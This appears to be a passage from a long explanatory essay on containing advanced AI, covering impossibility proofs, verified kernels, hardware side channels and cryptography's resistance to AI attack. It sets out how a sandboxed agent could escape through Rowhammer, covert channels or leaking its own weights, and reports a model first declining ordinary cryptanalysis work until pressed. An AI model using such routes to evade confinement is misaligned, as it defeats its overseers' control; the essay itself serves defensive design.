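The impossibility proof in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, seems to rule out a guarantee of this kind. It uses the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure can do this for every program. If one existed, somebody could write a program that used it to predict whether the program itself would stop, and then did the opposite.

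Alfonseca and colleagues suppose that someone has a procedure, Harm(R, D), that always correctly decides whether program R will harm people when it receives input D. They then construct a program, HaltHarm(T, I), with two steps:

1. Run program T on input I.
2. Harm people.

The second step happens only if the first one finishes, so HaltHarm harms people exactly when T halts on I. Applying Harm to it would therefore reveal whether T halts on I. No procedure can decide that for every T and I, so Harm can't exist.

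This shows that no procedure can judge every program. To apply the result to AI, the paper also assumes that a superintelligence can simulate any program and can take at least one harmful action. It concludes that nobody can compute a complete solution to the containment problem. At best, people could decide whether a machine is harmful with some small rate of error.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre at Cambridge, objected in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that engineers only need to judge the programs they build. People can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. An example in the paper CSER was answering, by Alfonseca and colleagues, has since illustrated the point. A "busy beaver" is a simple machine that writes as many symbols as possible before it stops,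 and no procedure can identify busy beavers of every size. Alfonseca and colleagues noted that nobody knew the answer for machines with five internal states, but in 2024 an online collaboration settled that case with a computer-checked proof.

CSER also suggested that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. This seems less persuasive now that AI agents routinely write and run their own code. But containment by a kernel doesn't need it. Compare two tasks:

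- For each program R, decide whether R will harm people.
- Prove that every program R, when it runs on this kernel under this policy, changes only the data that the policy allows.

Both concern every possible program, but the first requires a separate answer for each one, while the second requires only a single proof about the kernel. The seL4 team has produced such a proof, and, as with tracing tokens, it doesn't require anyone to predict what R will do.

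The two sides also define containment differently. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some strategy stops it from acting when it would do harm and otherwise lets it act. A kernel doesn't meet this standard, because it blocks many harmless actions along with the harmful ones. Alfonseca and colleagues' proof even relies on isolation. It requires the first step of HaltHarm to be harmless whatever T does, which they justify by saying that a Turing machine "is isolated from the external world".

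"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" discusses formal verification but dismisses it as useful only for highly restricted programs and inputs, whereas a superintelligence would take the state of the world as input. This is a fair objection to verifying the AI, but not to verifying the kernel, a small program that people designed to make proof possible. The paper's theorem, that no general test for harmlessness can be right about every program, is a stronger objection to a different plan, in which people hold an AI in a perfect box, examine it and release it once it passes such a test.

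### Provably safe systems

A checker doesn't have to classify every program correctly as safe or unsafe if it may reject the ones it can't classify. It can require each program to come with a proof of its own safety and reject any program without a valid one. George Necula developed this idea, called proof-carrying code, in the 1990s. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want to use it as the basis for much of society's protection against artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can match people at most tasks.

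They propose that AI systems first discover useful knowledge and algorithms, then turn these into ordinary code that carries proofs. A global standard would then require powerful hardware to run only code whose proof meets a specification suited to the risk. Similar rules would govern machines in the physical world, so that a DNA synthesiser or a drone would not operate without a proof of safety. People would keep control of the specifications, with help from AI.

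The plan relies on proofs being hard to find but easy to check. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a proof checker of only 300 lines of code, whose running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof. People could therefore let an untrusted AI system search for proofs, since the checker would still reject a false theorem. They write that however intelligent the system is, "it can't do what's provably impossible".

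They expect that most of the powerful programs people finally deploy would not be neural networks, whose workings look too messy to verify, and they acknowledge that this part of the plan is controversial. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, broadly favours using AI to produce verified software but doesn't see this as a substitute for work on AI safety. The speaker argues that anyone who built verified tools instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

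*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) gives the most detailed criticism. Its main objection is that proofs are about symbols and apply to the physical world only as far as the symbols describe it accurately. For example, engineers used formal verification on software for the Perseverance lander, but this did not guarantee a safe landing on Mars. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

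Dickson also argues that the most serious threats are far too complicated to model. To prove that a new virus is harmless, he says, someone would have to simulate its effects on a whole human body for years. In 2022, researchers were near their limit when simulating one very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The starting data would also be hard to collect. Google's scientists took years to map about a millionth of a human brain, and the map produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Dickson doubts that AI will remove these obstacles before the threats arrive. He adds that even with a valid proof about a machine, people would need to physically inspect the machine repeatedly to know that it was the one the proof described.

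One commenter on Dickson's post replied that the virus example is an objection to a stronger claim than the proposals depend on. Tegmark and Omohundro's examples include a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens, which is a much narrower requirement than never making anything harmful. The reply seems right, although the synthesiser could still make a dangerous sequence that isn't on its list of prohibited pathogens.

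Omohundro also replied, agreeing with most of Dickson's specific points but drawing different conclusions. He argued that engineers can design both software and physical systems so that proofs about them are feasible, and that physics and engineering already supply precise models for most everyday purposes. He expected AI systems to become much better at proving theorems within a couple of years, so that verification would need far fewer resources. When another reader asked whether he hoped to prove that an AGI would behave safely, he said he was focused on protecting infrastructure from attack by AI, which means software without security holes, cryptography without mathematical weaknesses, hardware that doesn't leak signals and social institutions that resist manipulation.

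Proving isolation is much closer to what the seL4 team achieved than proving that a program is harmless. An isolation theorem refers only to things inside a computer, such as memory, tokens and messages, so all of its terms can be defined exactly. To prove that a program is harmless, someone would have to define harm and model everything the program could affect. This is hard even without any biology. For example, if a confined agent may send requests to certain websites, the kernel can guarantee that it contacts only those sites, but proving that no request could ever trigger a flaw in one of them would require an accurate model of the software on every site.

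The HACMS engineers chose requirements that avoided this problem. They proved, for example, that the aircraft would reject malformed or unauthorised messages, but they did not try to prove that authorised commands were safe. Cofer and colleagues explain that they treated any command from an authorised user as legitimate, even one that would crash the aircraft, because it would be a mistake to decide in advance what a military user might need to do. Similarly, a secure boundary around an AI system could ensure that only approved kinds of output get through, but not that people are wise to act on them.

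### The cost of proof

Verification takes so much work that it has mostly been limited to small programs. The seL4 project produced about 350 lines of kernel code per person-year. At that rate, ten million lines, a fraction of the Linux kernel's source code, would take about 29,000 person-years. The real figure would probably be higher because the parts of a large program interact in more ways. Developers must also update the proof as the code changes. By 2014, Klein and colleagues were maintaining 480,000 lines of proofs and specifications for a kernel of roughly 10,000 lines.

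AI has begun to do some of the work of writing proofs. The software company Galois reported in *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* that Anthropic's coding agent could complete many complex proof steps by itself but still needed an expert to manage the project. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to make verification much cheaper and more common. He thought writing proofs was one of the best uses for language models, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again.

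A proof that takes little effort might establish much less than the seL4 proofs do. For example, an AI system might prove that certain test programs built from a software library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This is much stronger than ordinary testing, which tries only a sample of inputs. But longer inputs could still cause a memory error, as could a program that uses the library differently. The proof also wouldn't show that the library gives correct results. A sandbox built from such libraries would have fewer flaws, but the proofs wouldn't show that it keeps one program's data from another.

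If proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining work will be deciding what to prove. *lf-lean*, from the verified-software group Theorem, describes a way to reduce this work for some kinds of task, such as translating code. People define once how to generate the specifications, and AI can then complete any number of verified translations without further oversight. It helps that a translation can be checked against the original program. A new access policy for an AI agent has no such original, so people still have to decide what the agent should be able to reach.

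They also have to check that the theorem means what they think it means, especially if the AI system that wrote the proof is the one they want to contain. A proof checker would reject an invalid proof from that system but accept a valid proof of a property too weak to confine anything.

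## Hardware faults and unintended channels

A proof about software is a proof about a mathematical model of the machine that runs it. The chain of seL4 proofs, for instance, ends at the machine code and relies on a model of what each instruction does. To apply the result to a physical computer, the chain needs one more link:

B(physical machine) ⊆ B(machine code)

The left side stands for everything the computer can actually do while it runs the code. No proof about software can establish this link, because it is a claim about physical hardware. Engineers support it with tests and their knowledge of how chips work.

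A real machine can depart from the model in two ways. It might do something the model rules out, such as change a number in memory that no instruction wrote to. The theorem is still mathematically correct, but its conclusion may be false of that computer, and a program might alter data that the access policy protects. Or the machine might behave as the model predicts but also have effects the model leaves out, such as taking longer over some operations than others. The theorem's conclusion then still holds, but a program may be able to learn secrets from the timing, which the theorem doesn't cover.

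### Covert channels, side channels and hardware faults

*Time Protection* (Ge, Chothia and colleagues, 2018) classifies unintended routes for information by whether the sender cooperates. In a covert channel, one program leaks information to another on purpose. In a side channel, an attacker picks up information that a program gives away by doing its normal work.

The same hardware often makes both side channels and covert channels possible. For example, programs that share a processor cache compete for space in it, so changes in one program's speed can reveal something about another. Covert channels can carry more information because the sender and receiver cooperate.

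A hardware fault makes the machine compute a wrong result or corrupt stored data, whereas channels only reveal information. Suppose two AI agents run in separate sandboxes on one computer, alongside a program that holds a private key. A covert channel would let the agents exchange messages that their sandboxes are supposed to block. A side channel might let one of them work out the key. A fault might change the kernel's record of what an agent may access, and the kernel would then enforce the wrong limits.

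An AI on an isolated machine gains little by causing radio emissions unless something outside receives them and acts on them. But an ordinary device can act as a receiver. *Side Channels Are Common* (Schneier, 2024) highlights research showing that the microphones built into PCs pick up electromagnetic leakage from the computer's own processing, and that an internet call can carry it to whoever is on the other end, even after compression.

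### Rowhammer

Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, in cells arranged in rows. Kernel designers assumed that using one row leaves the others unchanged. In 2014, Yoongu Kim and colleagues reported that repeated access to a row could flip bits in the rows next to it, an effect now called Rowhammer. A program with access only to its own memory could therefore change memory that belonged to something else. Kim's team found errors in 110 of 129 memory modules, including most of those from each of three manufacturers, according to lecture slides in MIT's *RowHammer*. In 2015, researchers at Google showed that an ordinary program could use such errors to take over the operating system.

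The oldest module in which Kim and colleagues found errors dated from 2010, so manufacturers had been selling affected memory for about four years. Intel had applied for a patent on a countermeasure in 2012, so the industry knew about the problem before the public did.

Manufacturers responded by adding defences to the next generation of memory, DDR4. These defences refresh the charge in rows at risk, but researchers found ways past them. The problem also gets worse as manufacturers pack cells more tightly, so each generation needs stronger protection than the one before. Kaspersky's *Phoenix* describes a demonstration on the current generation, DDR5, in which researchers gained an administrator's permissions.

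Rowhammer attacks can also start from graphics processors, which run most large AI models. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) cites three papers on such attacks from one 2026 conference, including one in which a program raised its own privileges. At least two of them concern the type of memory found on graphics cards. The processors in the largest AI data centres mostly use another type, so the results may not apply to them.

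*SoK* (2025) surveys a decade of proposed defences, and *From Fleet to Lab* (2026) re-examines an industrial one. Defences can also create new problems. *Loaded Dice* (2026), which proposes a defence of its own, cites a 2025 paper on a type of protection that counts how often programs use each row. The counting opened a timing channel that programs could use to leak information.

### Spectre and Meltdown

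Modern processors save time by predicting which instructions a program will need next and running them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results. In January 2018, several groups of researchers announced that this discarded work leaves traces in the cache, which a program can detect through timing. Designers had assumed that it left nothing a program could observe.

The Meltdown flaw affected most Intel processors and let an ordinary program read the kernel's memory, which the processor was supposed to keep hidden. The Spectre flaw also affected chips from AMD and Arm, and could make a correctly written program leak its own secrets. The processor design that allowed both flaws dated from the mid-1990s, so the false assumption that processors kept such data hidden had lasted more than twenty years, even though these were some of the most closely studied machines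 in the world.

Ge and colleagues note that engineers had usually considered covert channels a lesser threat than side channels, because a covert channel needs an insider to leak the information. Spectre undermined this view, because the attacker can make the victim's own discarded instructions leak it.

Operating systems dealt with Meltdown by moving most of the kernel's memory out of its reach, which slowed them somewhat, and later processors removed the flaw. The developers of seL4 added a similar protection for Intel machines, although no step in their proofs had been wrong. Spectre has been harder to fix because processors get much of their speed from guessing. Manufacturers and software developers have blocked one variant after another, but researchers have kept finding more. In 2025, a group at ETH Zurich showed that on several generations of AMD processors and some Intel ones, a program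 inside a virtual machine could read secrets from the software running that virtual machine. Linux developers issued a patch. Cloud companies rely on the boundary between virtual machines and the software running them to keep customers apart, and many AI sandboxes rely on it too.

### Time protection

The confidentiality proof for seL4 would not have ruled out Spectre, because the verification has "no concept of time", in the words of *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019). Ge and colleagues add that the proof doesn't cover parts of the machine that are not visible to the kernel.

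Ge and colleagues argue that an operating system should protect time much as it protects memory, and they built a version of seL4 that does so. Before a processor core switches from one program to another, the kernel clears the core's small caches and its record of past branch predictions. Clearing takes longer when there is more to clear, and a program could use that difference to send a message, so the kernel makes every switch take as long as the worst case.

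Clearing the large cache that several cores share would be too slow, and it wouldn't help against programs that run at the same time. The kernel divides this cache instead. The number of separate parts it can make is

S / (w × P)

where S is the size of the cache, w is the number of places in it where any given item can go, and P is the size of the blocks in which the kernel hands out memory. An 8 MB cache with w = 16 and 4 KB blocks gives 128 parts, enough to give many programs their own. A 32 KB cache with w = 8 gives only one part, which is why the kernel has to clear the small caches. The kernel's own code leaves traces in the cache too, so each isolated group of programs gets a separate copy of the kernel.

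Ge and colleagues tested the design on Arm and Intel-type processors and found it effective with low overhead, "within limitations of present hardware". One limitation that matters a great deal for AI is that programs running at the same moment can signal to each other by how heavily they use the connection to memory. They thought this was probably impossible to prevent on existing machines, so to confine a program that is trying to leak information, they assumed that only one isolated group of programs runs at a time. Two AI agents that must not communicate would have to take turns on the computer or use different ones. For cloud services, where taking turns would waste too much capacity, the design aims only to stop side channels.

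Researchers have also worked towards a proof that a system has no timing channels. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) presents a mathematical model of time protection that could connect to seL4's existing proofs, and notes that nobody had yet completed such a proof. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* predicts success only for processors that honour a contract under which the kernel can clear or divide everything that affects timing. Even a finished proof would not cover shared components that the chip's maker hadn't documented, or radio emissions, which are outside the model.

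### Hardware altered before delivery

The weaknesses behind Rowhammer and Spectre were accidental, but someone could also build one into a chip deliberately. Miller, Peterson and Duettmann, who are otherwise among the most confident defenders of digital boundaries, concede that they have no good answer to this. A proof that a chip's design is secure doesn't help if the factory made a different chip. They write that most research on hardware security deals with tampering after manufacture, and that researchers have already demonstrated hidden trapdoors that are extremely hard to detect. They also think it likely that the US National Security Agency has secretly ordered Intel and AMD to install trapdoors, but they offer no direct evidence and seem to be guessing from how the agency has treated software companies.

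Their underlying argument, which doesn't depend on the guess, is that no manufacturer can make hardware that is both competitive and credibly correct. Buyers can reduce their dependence on the manufacturer, for example by using programmable chips and loading the circuit in a random arrangement, so that the factory can't know which part of the chip will do the sensitive work. But they say all such methods cost vastly more than building a correct machine, and they expect people to pay for this only in a few areas, such as commerce that relies on cryptography. Large AI models seem to be poor candidates for these methods because they need enormous numbers of fast processors, but a small device that guards an AI system's outputs might be a good one.

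*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examines the hardware supply chain and side channels as separate parts of data-centre security. It is largely about protecting AI projects from rival states. A hardware trapdoor is a more direct threat there than it is to containment, because a spy who planted one knows how to use it, whereas a confined AI would have to discover it and then learn how to trigger it. The threat to containment would grow if AI systems helped design the chips that later confined them.

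### The argument from unknown physical effects

*We'd Lose*, another online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, calls trying to contain a superintelligent AI "a dicey affair", partly because such a system would use physical effects its builders had not considered. In a comment on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, a 2022 forum post, Yudkowsky asked whether supposedly secure systems would be "formally unhackable even taking into account hardware vulnerabilities like Rowhammer". *Rich domain*, a set of notes from Arbital, a website for which Yudkowsky wrote extensively, advises designers to assume that a smarter intelligence could find "the tiniest loophole" in their reasoning about safety.

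In one experiment, researchers used an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random variations and keeps the best, to design a circuit that would produce a regular signal. One resulting circuit worked as a radio and picked up a signal from a nearby computer. The algorithm had no built-in knowledge of physics, so finding an effect that designers overlooked doesn't always take much intelligence. But the algorithm could test each circuit on real equipment and get a score for it. A confined AI can experiment only with what it can control and measure from inside, and some of its failures might alert the operators.

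Omohundro notes that engineers rely on a stack of models, in which the digital description of a chip rests on a description of its layout, which rests on the physics of its materials. He thinks weak models are often good enough against human attackers, but that powerful AI systems would look for the places where a model fails. He concludes that engineers must model the lower layers as well, which is a more hopeful conclusion than Yudkowsky's. A commenter on the forum post *Side-channels* infers from the many known leaks in modern processors that there are probably plenty of unknown ones.

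In reply to Yudkowsky's comment, a user called anonymousaisafety, who describes a career in hardware and software systems, argued that Rowhammer works only if many conditions hold at once. The attacker has to know the exact hardware and software, run code on the machine and have minutes to days without interruption. The machine must not correct its memory errors quickly or compare its results with those of other machines. It also must not crash, and the commenter thinks a crash is by far the most common outcome. Eight years after Rowhammer's discovery, the commenter knew of dozens of laboratory demonstrations but no real attacks, while criminals were still leaving infected USB drives for people to find.

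These reasons not to worry about Rowhammer are good ones for a bank, but weaker when the attacker is an AI agent in a sandbox. The agent already runs its own code on the machine, often for hours, and may be able to find out what hardware it is on. It matters little that an attack works on only one type of machine if that is the type the agent needs to defeat. Real attacks are also lacking partly because criminals have easier methods, which a good sandbox is meant to take away. The commenter agrees about this case, and writes that anyone who lets strangers run code on a general-purpose computer should expect to lose. The condition about error correction has also weakened since 2022, because researchers have demonstrated a complete Rowhammer attack on servers with error-correcting DDR4 memory.

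How much an attack's unreliability protects a sandbox depends on what the operators do after a crash. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 20% chance of crashing the machine. If the operators shut the agent down permanently after the first crash, its chance of succeeding before then is 1/(1 + 20), or about 5%. If the machine restarts automatically and the agent carries on, its chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

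Past surprises don't show that every machine has a gap that a program inside it can use. Rowhammer, Spectre and Meltdown show that the models of widely used machines were incomplete, and it would be surprising if they were complete now. But to use an unknown effect, a program would have to be able to trigger or observe it, and the effect would have to reach something that matters. All three surprises came from hardware that manufacturers had made dense or fast rather than simple, and in the main attacks the hostile code shared a processor or memory with its target. A slow, simple chip with no caches or speculative execution can't have Spectre. Without limits, the argument from unknown effects also applies equally to every possible machine, so it can't help a designer choose between a good one and a bad one.

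Some proposals would remove what a program needs to exploit a gap. Ge and colleagues mention that a program with no access to real time can't use timing channels, though they consider this infeasible outside very constrained settings. *I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy* goes further and suggests removing every source of unpredictability from the sandbox. The post argues that only random hardware errors would then remain, and that these are useless for escape because nobody can learn anything from random data. Rowhammer errors aren't purely random, however, because the program's own activity causes them. The argument might still work for a machine whose memory isn't vulnerable to Rowhammer.

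The researcher known as Davidad thinks defenders can win outright in software. In his talk *flexHEG*, about a design for tamper-resistant AI chips, he says securing hardware against electromagnetic and physical attacks is "less clearly possible". He is still fairly optimistic because physical effects are local. Anything that leaves a box has to pass through its surface and gets weaker with distance, so he thinks engineers should be able to list every way out and block each one with noise.

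This seems more promising for the outside of a box than for two programs on one chip, where there is no surface between them. Noise also slows a leak without stopping it. The most information that a noisy channel can carry, in bits per second, is

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

where B is the range of frequencies in hertz and S/N is the strength of the signal divided by that of the noise. With a range of 1,000 hertz and noise a thousand times stronger than the signal, C is about 1.4. At that rate a 256-bit key could in theory leak in about three minutes, but a file of a trillion bytes, roughly the size of a large AI model, would take more than 100,000 years. Noise of this strength would therefore do much more to stop a model from sending out a copy of itself than to keep a short secret safe, and a designer who relied on it would do better to leave the keys off the machine.

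## Whether cryptography stays unbroken against capable AI

A kernel checks a program's requests against a list that the program can't alter, whereas cryptographic authorisation grants access to any program that supplies the right number. An AI system that worked out the number would pass the check without exploiting any flaw in the software or hardware, so mathematical ability matters most directly in this part of a containment design.

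### Keys and signatures as access checks

Suppose a company runs an AI agent in a sandbox and lets only one manager widen the agent's access. She signs each new access policy with a private key, which she keeps on a device the agent can't reach. The computer running the sandbox uses the matching public key to check the signature against the exact text of the policy, and ignores any policy that fails. Even if the agent can read the public key, the checking program and every policy the manager has ever signed, it shouldn't be able to forge a valid signature.

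Secret keys protect data in a similar way. The company might encrypt its customer records with a symmetric cipher, which uses the same key to scramble and unscramble data. The agent could then have a complete copy of the scrambled file and learn little from it except its length. An attacker who steals either kind of key can get past the protection without breaking the cryptography.

Engineers treat a cryptographic check as unbreakable in practice if every known attack would take more computation than an attacker could carry out. A machine that tries 10¹⁸ keys a second would need about 5 trillion years on average to guess a 128-bit secret key. Intelligence doesn't help with guessing a randomly chosen key, because the key has no pattern to find.

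That figure doesn't rule out a weakness in the cipher that would let an attacker skip most of the keys. If a mathematician or an AI found a way to narrow the search from 2¹²⁸ keys to 2⁶⁴, the same machine would need about nine seconds. A cipher like this therefore has only computational security, meaning that breaking it takes more computation than anyone has, assuming no shortcut exists. Unconditional security would hold even against an attacker with unlimited computing power.

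Public-key schemes, which include digital signatures, are more exposed to shortcuts because the public key determines the private one. In RSA, the oldest practical scheme, the public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who finds the two primes can compute the private key. Finding that 3,233 is 53 × 61 takes a moment, but nobody knows a feasible way to factor a 925-digit product. Still, mathematicians have found methods much faster than trying divisors one by one, so engineers rate an RSA key of that size, 3,072 bits, as only about as strong as a 128-bit secret key.

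Elliptic-curve cryptography, a newer family of public-key schemes, gets the same rated strength from keys of only 256 bits. The keys can be short because researchers had published no comparable shortcut for well-chosen curves. Short keys also leave less margin if somebody finds such a shortcut.

### What nobody has proved

Many cryptographic schemes come with a proof that an efficient attack would also give an efficient way to solve a particular mathematical problem (Hurst, 2026, *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*). How hard that problem is remains an open question.

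Part of the difficulty is that nobody had settled whether P equals NP by early December 2026. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check that quickly. In public-key cryptography, an attacker can quickly check whether a private key matches a public one, so if P equalled NP and the proof supplied a fast enough method, she could also find the private key quickly.

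Secure cryptography requires more than P and NP being different. If they differ, some problems in NP have hard cases, but these might be rare, whereas nearly every key that a computer generates at random has to be hard to break. A proof that they differ would also describe how difficulty grows as problems get larger, and might have no bearing on how hard it is to break a 256-bit key. And the problems that cryptographers use, such as factoring, are not known to be among the hardest in NP, so factoring could turn out to be easy even if P and NP differ.

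Public-key encryption also needs a calculation that is easy in one direction and hard to reverse, except for someone who holds a secret. Few known mathematical problems have this structure. In 1995 the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo described a possible world, which he called Minicrypt, where calculations that are hard to reverse exist but public-key encryption doesn't. Nobody has ruled out that we live in Minicrypt. Digital signatures would still work there, because researchers have shown how to build them from any calculation that is hard to reverse.

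No public-key scheme can have an unconditional proof of security, because an attacker with unlimited computing power can always try private keys until one matches the public key.

### Whether hard problems would bind a superintelligence

The investment firm Pebblebed makes the optimistic case in its essay *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*. It notes that computer science has many theorems about hardness but none about intelligence. The hardness theorems are about problems rather than methods for solving them, so they cover every method that any mind could devise, on any machine that works like the computers people know how to build. According to the essay, designers who made an AI's obstacles out of hard problems would have "boxes that no intelligence can escape". Cryptographers already work this way, and the essay says serious people are mostly not worried that strong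 AI will make cryptography useless.

The essay concedes that nobody has proved that P and NP differ, but calls this a tiny opening because all serious people who study the question believe they differ. Its examples of hard problems, such as planning the shortest route through a list of cities, are among the hardest in NP, but most cryptography relies on problems that probably aren't. Confidence that P and NP differ therefore doesn't justify the same confidence in any particular cipher or signature scheme.

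A truly hard problem is hard for everyone, including AI, but the problems that protect real systems may not be hard. The main evidence that they are is that people have tried to solve them and failed. This evidence is much stronger for some problems than for others. According to SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), by a security researcher at Columbia University, people have studied factoring for about 350 years. Elliptic-curve cryptography dates only from the 1980s, and some newer schemes have had a few years of attention from a small number of specialists. People's failures are also weaker evidence that a system better at mathematics than people would fail.

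An OpenAI model has refuted one well-known assumption about hardness, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and the company made the result public on 26 October 2026. Many researchers had relied on this assumption to argue that other problems are hard. The hypothesis concerns logical formulas with n true-or-false variables, in which each condition involves at most three variables. A computer can find out whether any combination of values satisfies such a formula by trying all 2ⁿ. The hypothesis says that although cleverer methods exist, the time needed must still grow exponentially with n. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the refutation does not establish that P equals NP.

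It also has almost no practical effect. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the best version of the new algorithm tries every combination unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. The observable universe contains around 2²⁶⁶ atoms, so the algorithm saves no time over exhaustive search on any formula that a computer could store.

Both sides can cite this result. An AI refuted a hardness conjecture that people had relied on, the kind of failure that sceptics of the optimistic case predicted. But the refutation did not break any cryptographic system, because a key has a fixed size and an attacker needs a method that works at that size. What AI systems have done to particular schemes is better evidence of whether an AI could get past a particular check.

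### AI attacks on ciphers and signatures

Anthropic had already found that its model Claude Mythos Preview could discover mistakes in cryptographic software, where programmers had implemented a sound algorithm incorrectly. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) reports that the model could also find weaknesses in the algorithms themselves.

Its most important result is a better attack on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Large quantum computers, if anyone builds them, could break RSA and elliptic-curve schemes, so the US standards institute NIST has been running public competitions to find "post-quantum" replacements. HAWK had passed two rounds of expert review over two years and was in the third. Mythos found, developed and verified the attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The researcher who worked with the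 model knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly helped with project management.

The attack roughly halves HAWK's effective key size. For HAWK-256, a small version meant for researchers to test, it cuts the expected work from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million, and it runs from start to finish. The larger versions for real use remain impractical to break. HAWK's designers could restore the original strength by doubling the key size, but this would remove much of the efficiency that made the scheme attractive.

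The other main result concerns AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers often study versions with fewer rounds to see how much margin the full cipher has. Mythos sped up the best attack of its type on the seven-round version by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack doesn't work on the full ten rounds. Even on seven, it requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice, which would take about 1.3 million years at 10¹⁸ messages a second.

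Anthropic's report also describes two preliminary results on weakened versions of other ciphers:

| Scheme | What the attack covers | Earlier cost | New cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | Whole scheme, small test size | 2⁶⁴ operations | 2³⁸ operations |
| AES-128 | 7 of 10 rounds | 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages and a very long computation | The same messages, 200 to 800 times less computation |
| LEA | 13 of 24 rounds | 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages and 2⁸⁶ steps | Under 2³⁰ messages and less than an hour on a desktop computer |
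| Serpent-128 | 6 of 32 rounds | Over 2⁷⁰ pairs of messages and 2⁹⁰ decryptions | Practical |

None of these results affected a system in use, and people have done worse damage to candidate standards. During an earlier NIST competition, researchers completely broke a scheme called SIKE in an hour on a laptop. HAWK is still significant because the model found in days a weakness that reviewers had missed for two years. Earlier research had shown what kind of weakness to look for but had not settled whether HAWK had it, and a model that can search the literature at length has an advantage in such cases.

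Symmetric ciphers seem likely to resist attack better than public-key schemes. Their designers can mix data in any messy way that is quick to compute, and can add rounds with little extra computation. A public-key scheme needs enough mathematical structure for the secret key to work, and an attacker may be able to exploit that structure. The results so far fit this pattern, although four schemes are a small sample.

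The AES work also gives a reason for caution when interpreting an AI's failure. At first Mythos wouldn't work on the problem and responded that nobody could improve on existing attacks. A researcher told it that models tend to think this and need a lot of prompting, and over the following days he kept asking for new ideas rather than easy ones. Someone who had stopped after the first attempts would have concluded that the model couldn't do it. Mythos took a week to discover the attack, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. An AI attacker wouldn't have to wait for people to check its reasoning if it could run the attack.

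### The lattice papers

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic released several papers on lattice cryptography, which relies on hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. NIST's main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for setting up encryption keys and ML-DSA for signatures, are based on structured lattices, whose extra regularity makes keys smaller and calculations faster. Other schemes use unstructured lattices, which are less efficient but may give an attacker less structure to exploit.

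The best-known paper describes a quantum algorithm for certain problems on structured lattices. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of outside cryptographers, gives its running time as roughly

n^(poly(k) · log n)

where n is the size of each structured component, k is the number of components and poly(k) is some fixed polynomial in k. If k stays the same, this grows much more slowly with n than anyone had expected. Ignoring k and all constant factors, for example, n^(log₂ n) is 2⁶⁴ when n is 256 and 2¹⁰⁰ when n is 1,024. An exponential cost of 2ⁿ would rise from 2²⁵⁶ to 2¹⁰²⁴.

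But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and get more security by increasing k, which makes the exponent larger. CIRG used AI models to optimise the attack and estimate how many operations it would need. Even with assumptions that favour the attacker, 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few for the attack to break the smallest version of either standard. The new algorithm is therefore much slower against these standards than previously known attacks, which are already far from feasible.

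Before the paper came out, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson concluded from its title that the structured problems could no longer count as hard for quantum computers, though he expected the attack to be impractical (Aaronson, 2026, *Now It Can Be Told*). Once he could read the details, he revised his assessment, writing that the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether someone can find a less demanding way to increase k (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*). Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, states that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography.

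The rest of Anthropic's findings were mostly reassuring. The company reported no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Other findings strengthened the theory behind unstructured lattices, and CIRG regards them as meaningful evidence that those schemes are secure. CIRG expects the attack on structured lattices to improve in the near future, and says the important question is whether the improvements will reduce the computation needed to break real standards. According to a Reuters report in Tsai's collection, Anthropic said the algorithm had lowered its "long-term confidence" in the two standards.

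Serious attempts to break a scheme are informative even when they fail. CIRG asks AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems they failed to break and how much effort they spent on each. If strong models attacked a scheme for months and made no progress, that would be better evidence of its security than the failures of human researchers, at least against models of similar ability.

### The warning about encryption in use

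On 2 December, two days after the lattice papers, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces part of the announcement, which refers to recent discoveries, disclosed by AI companies, "that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the call that night.

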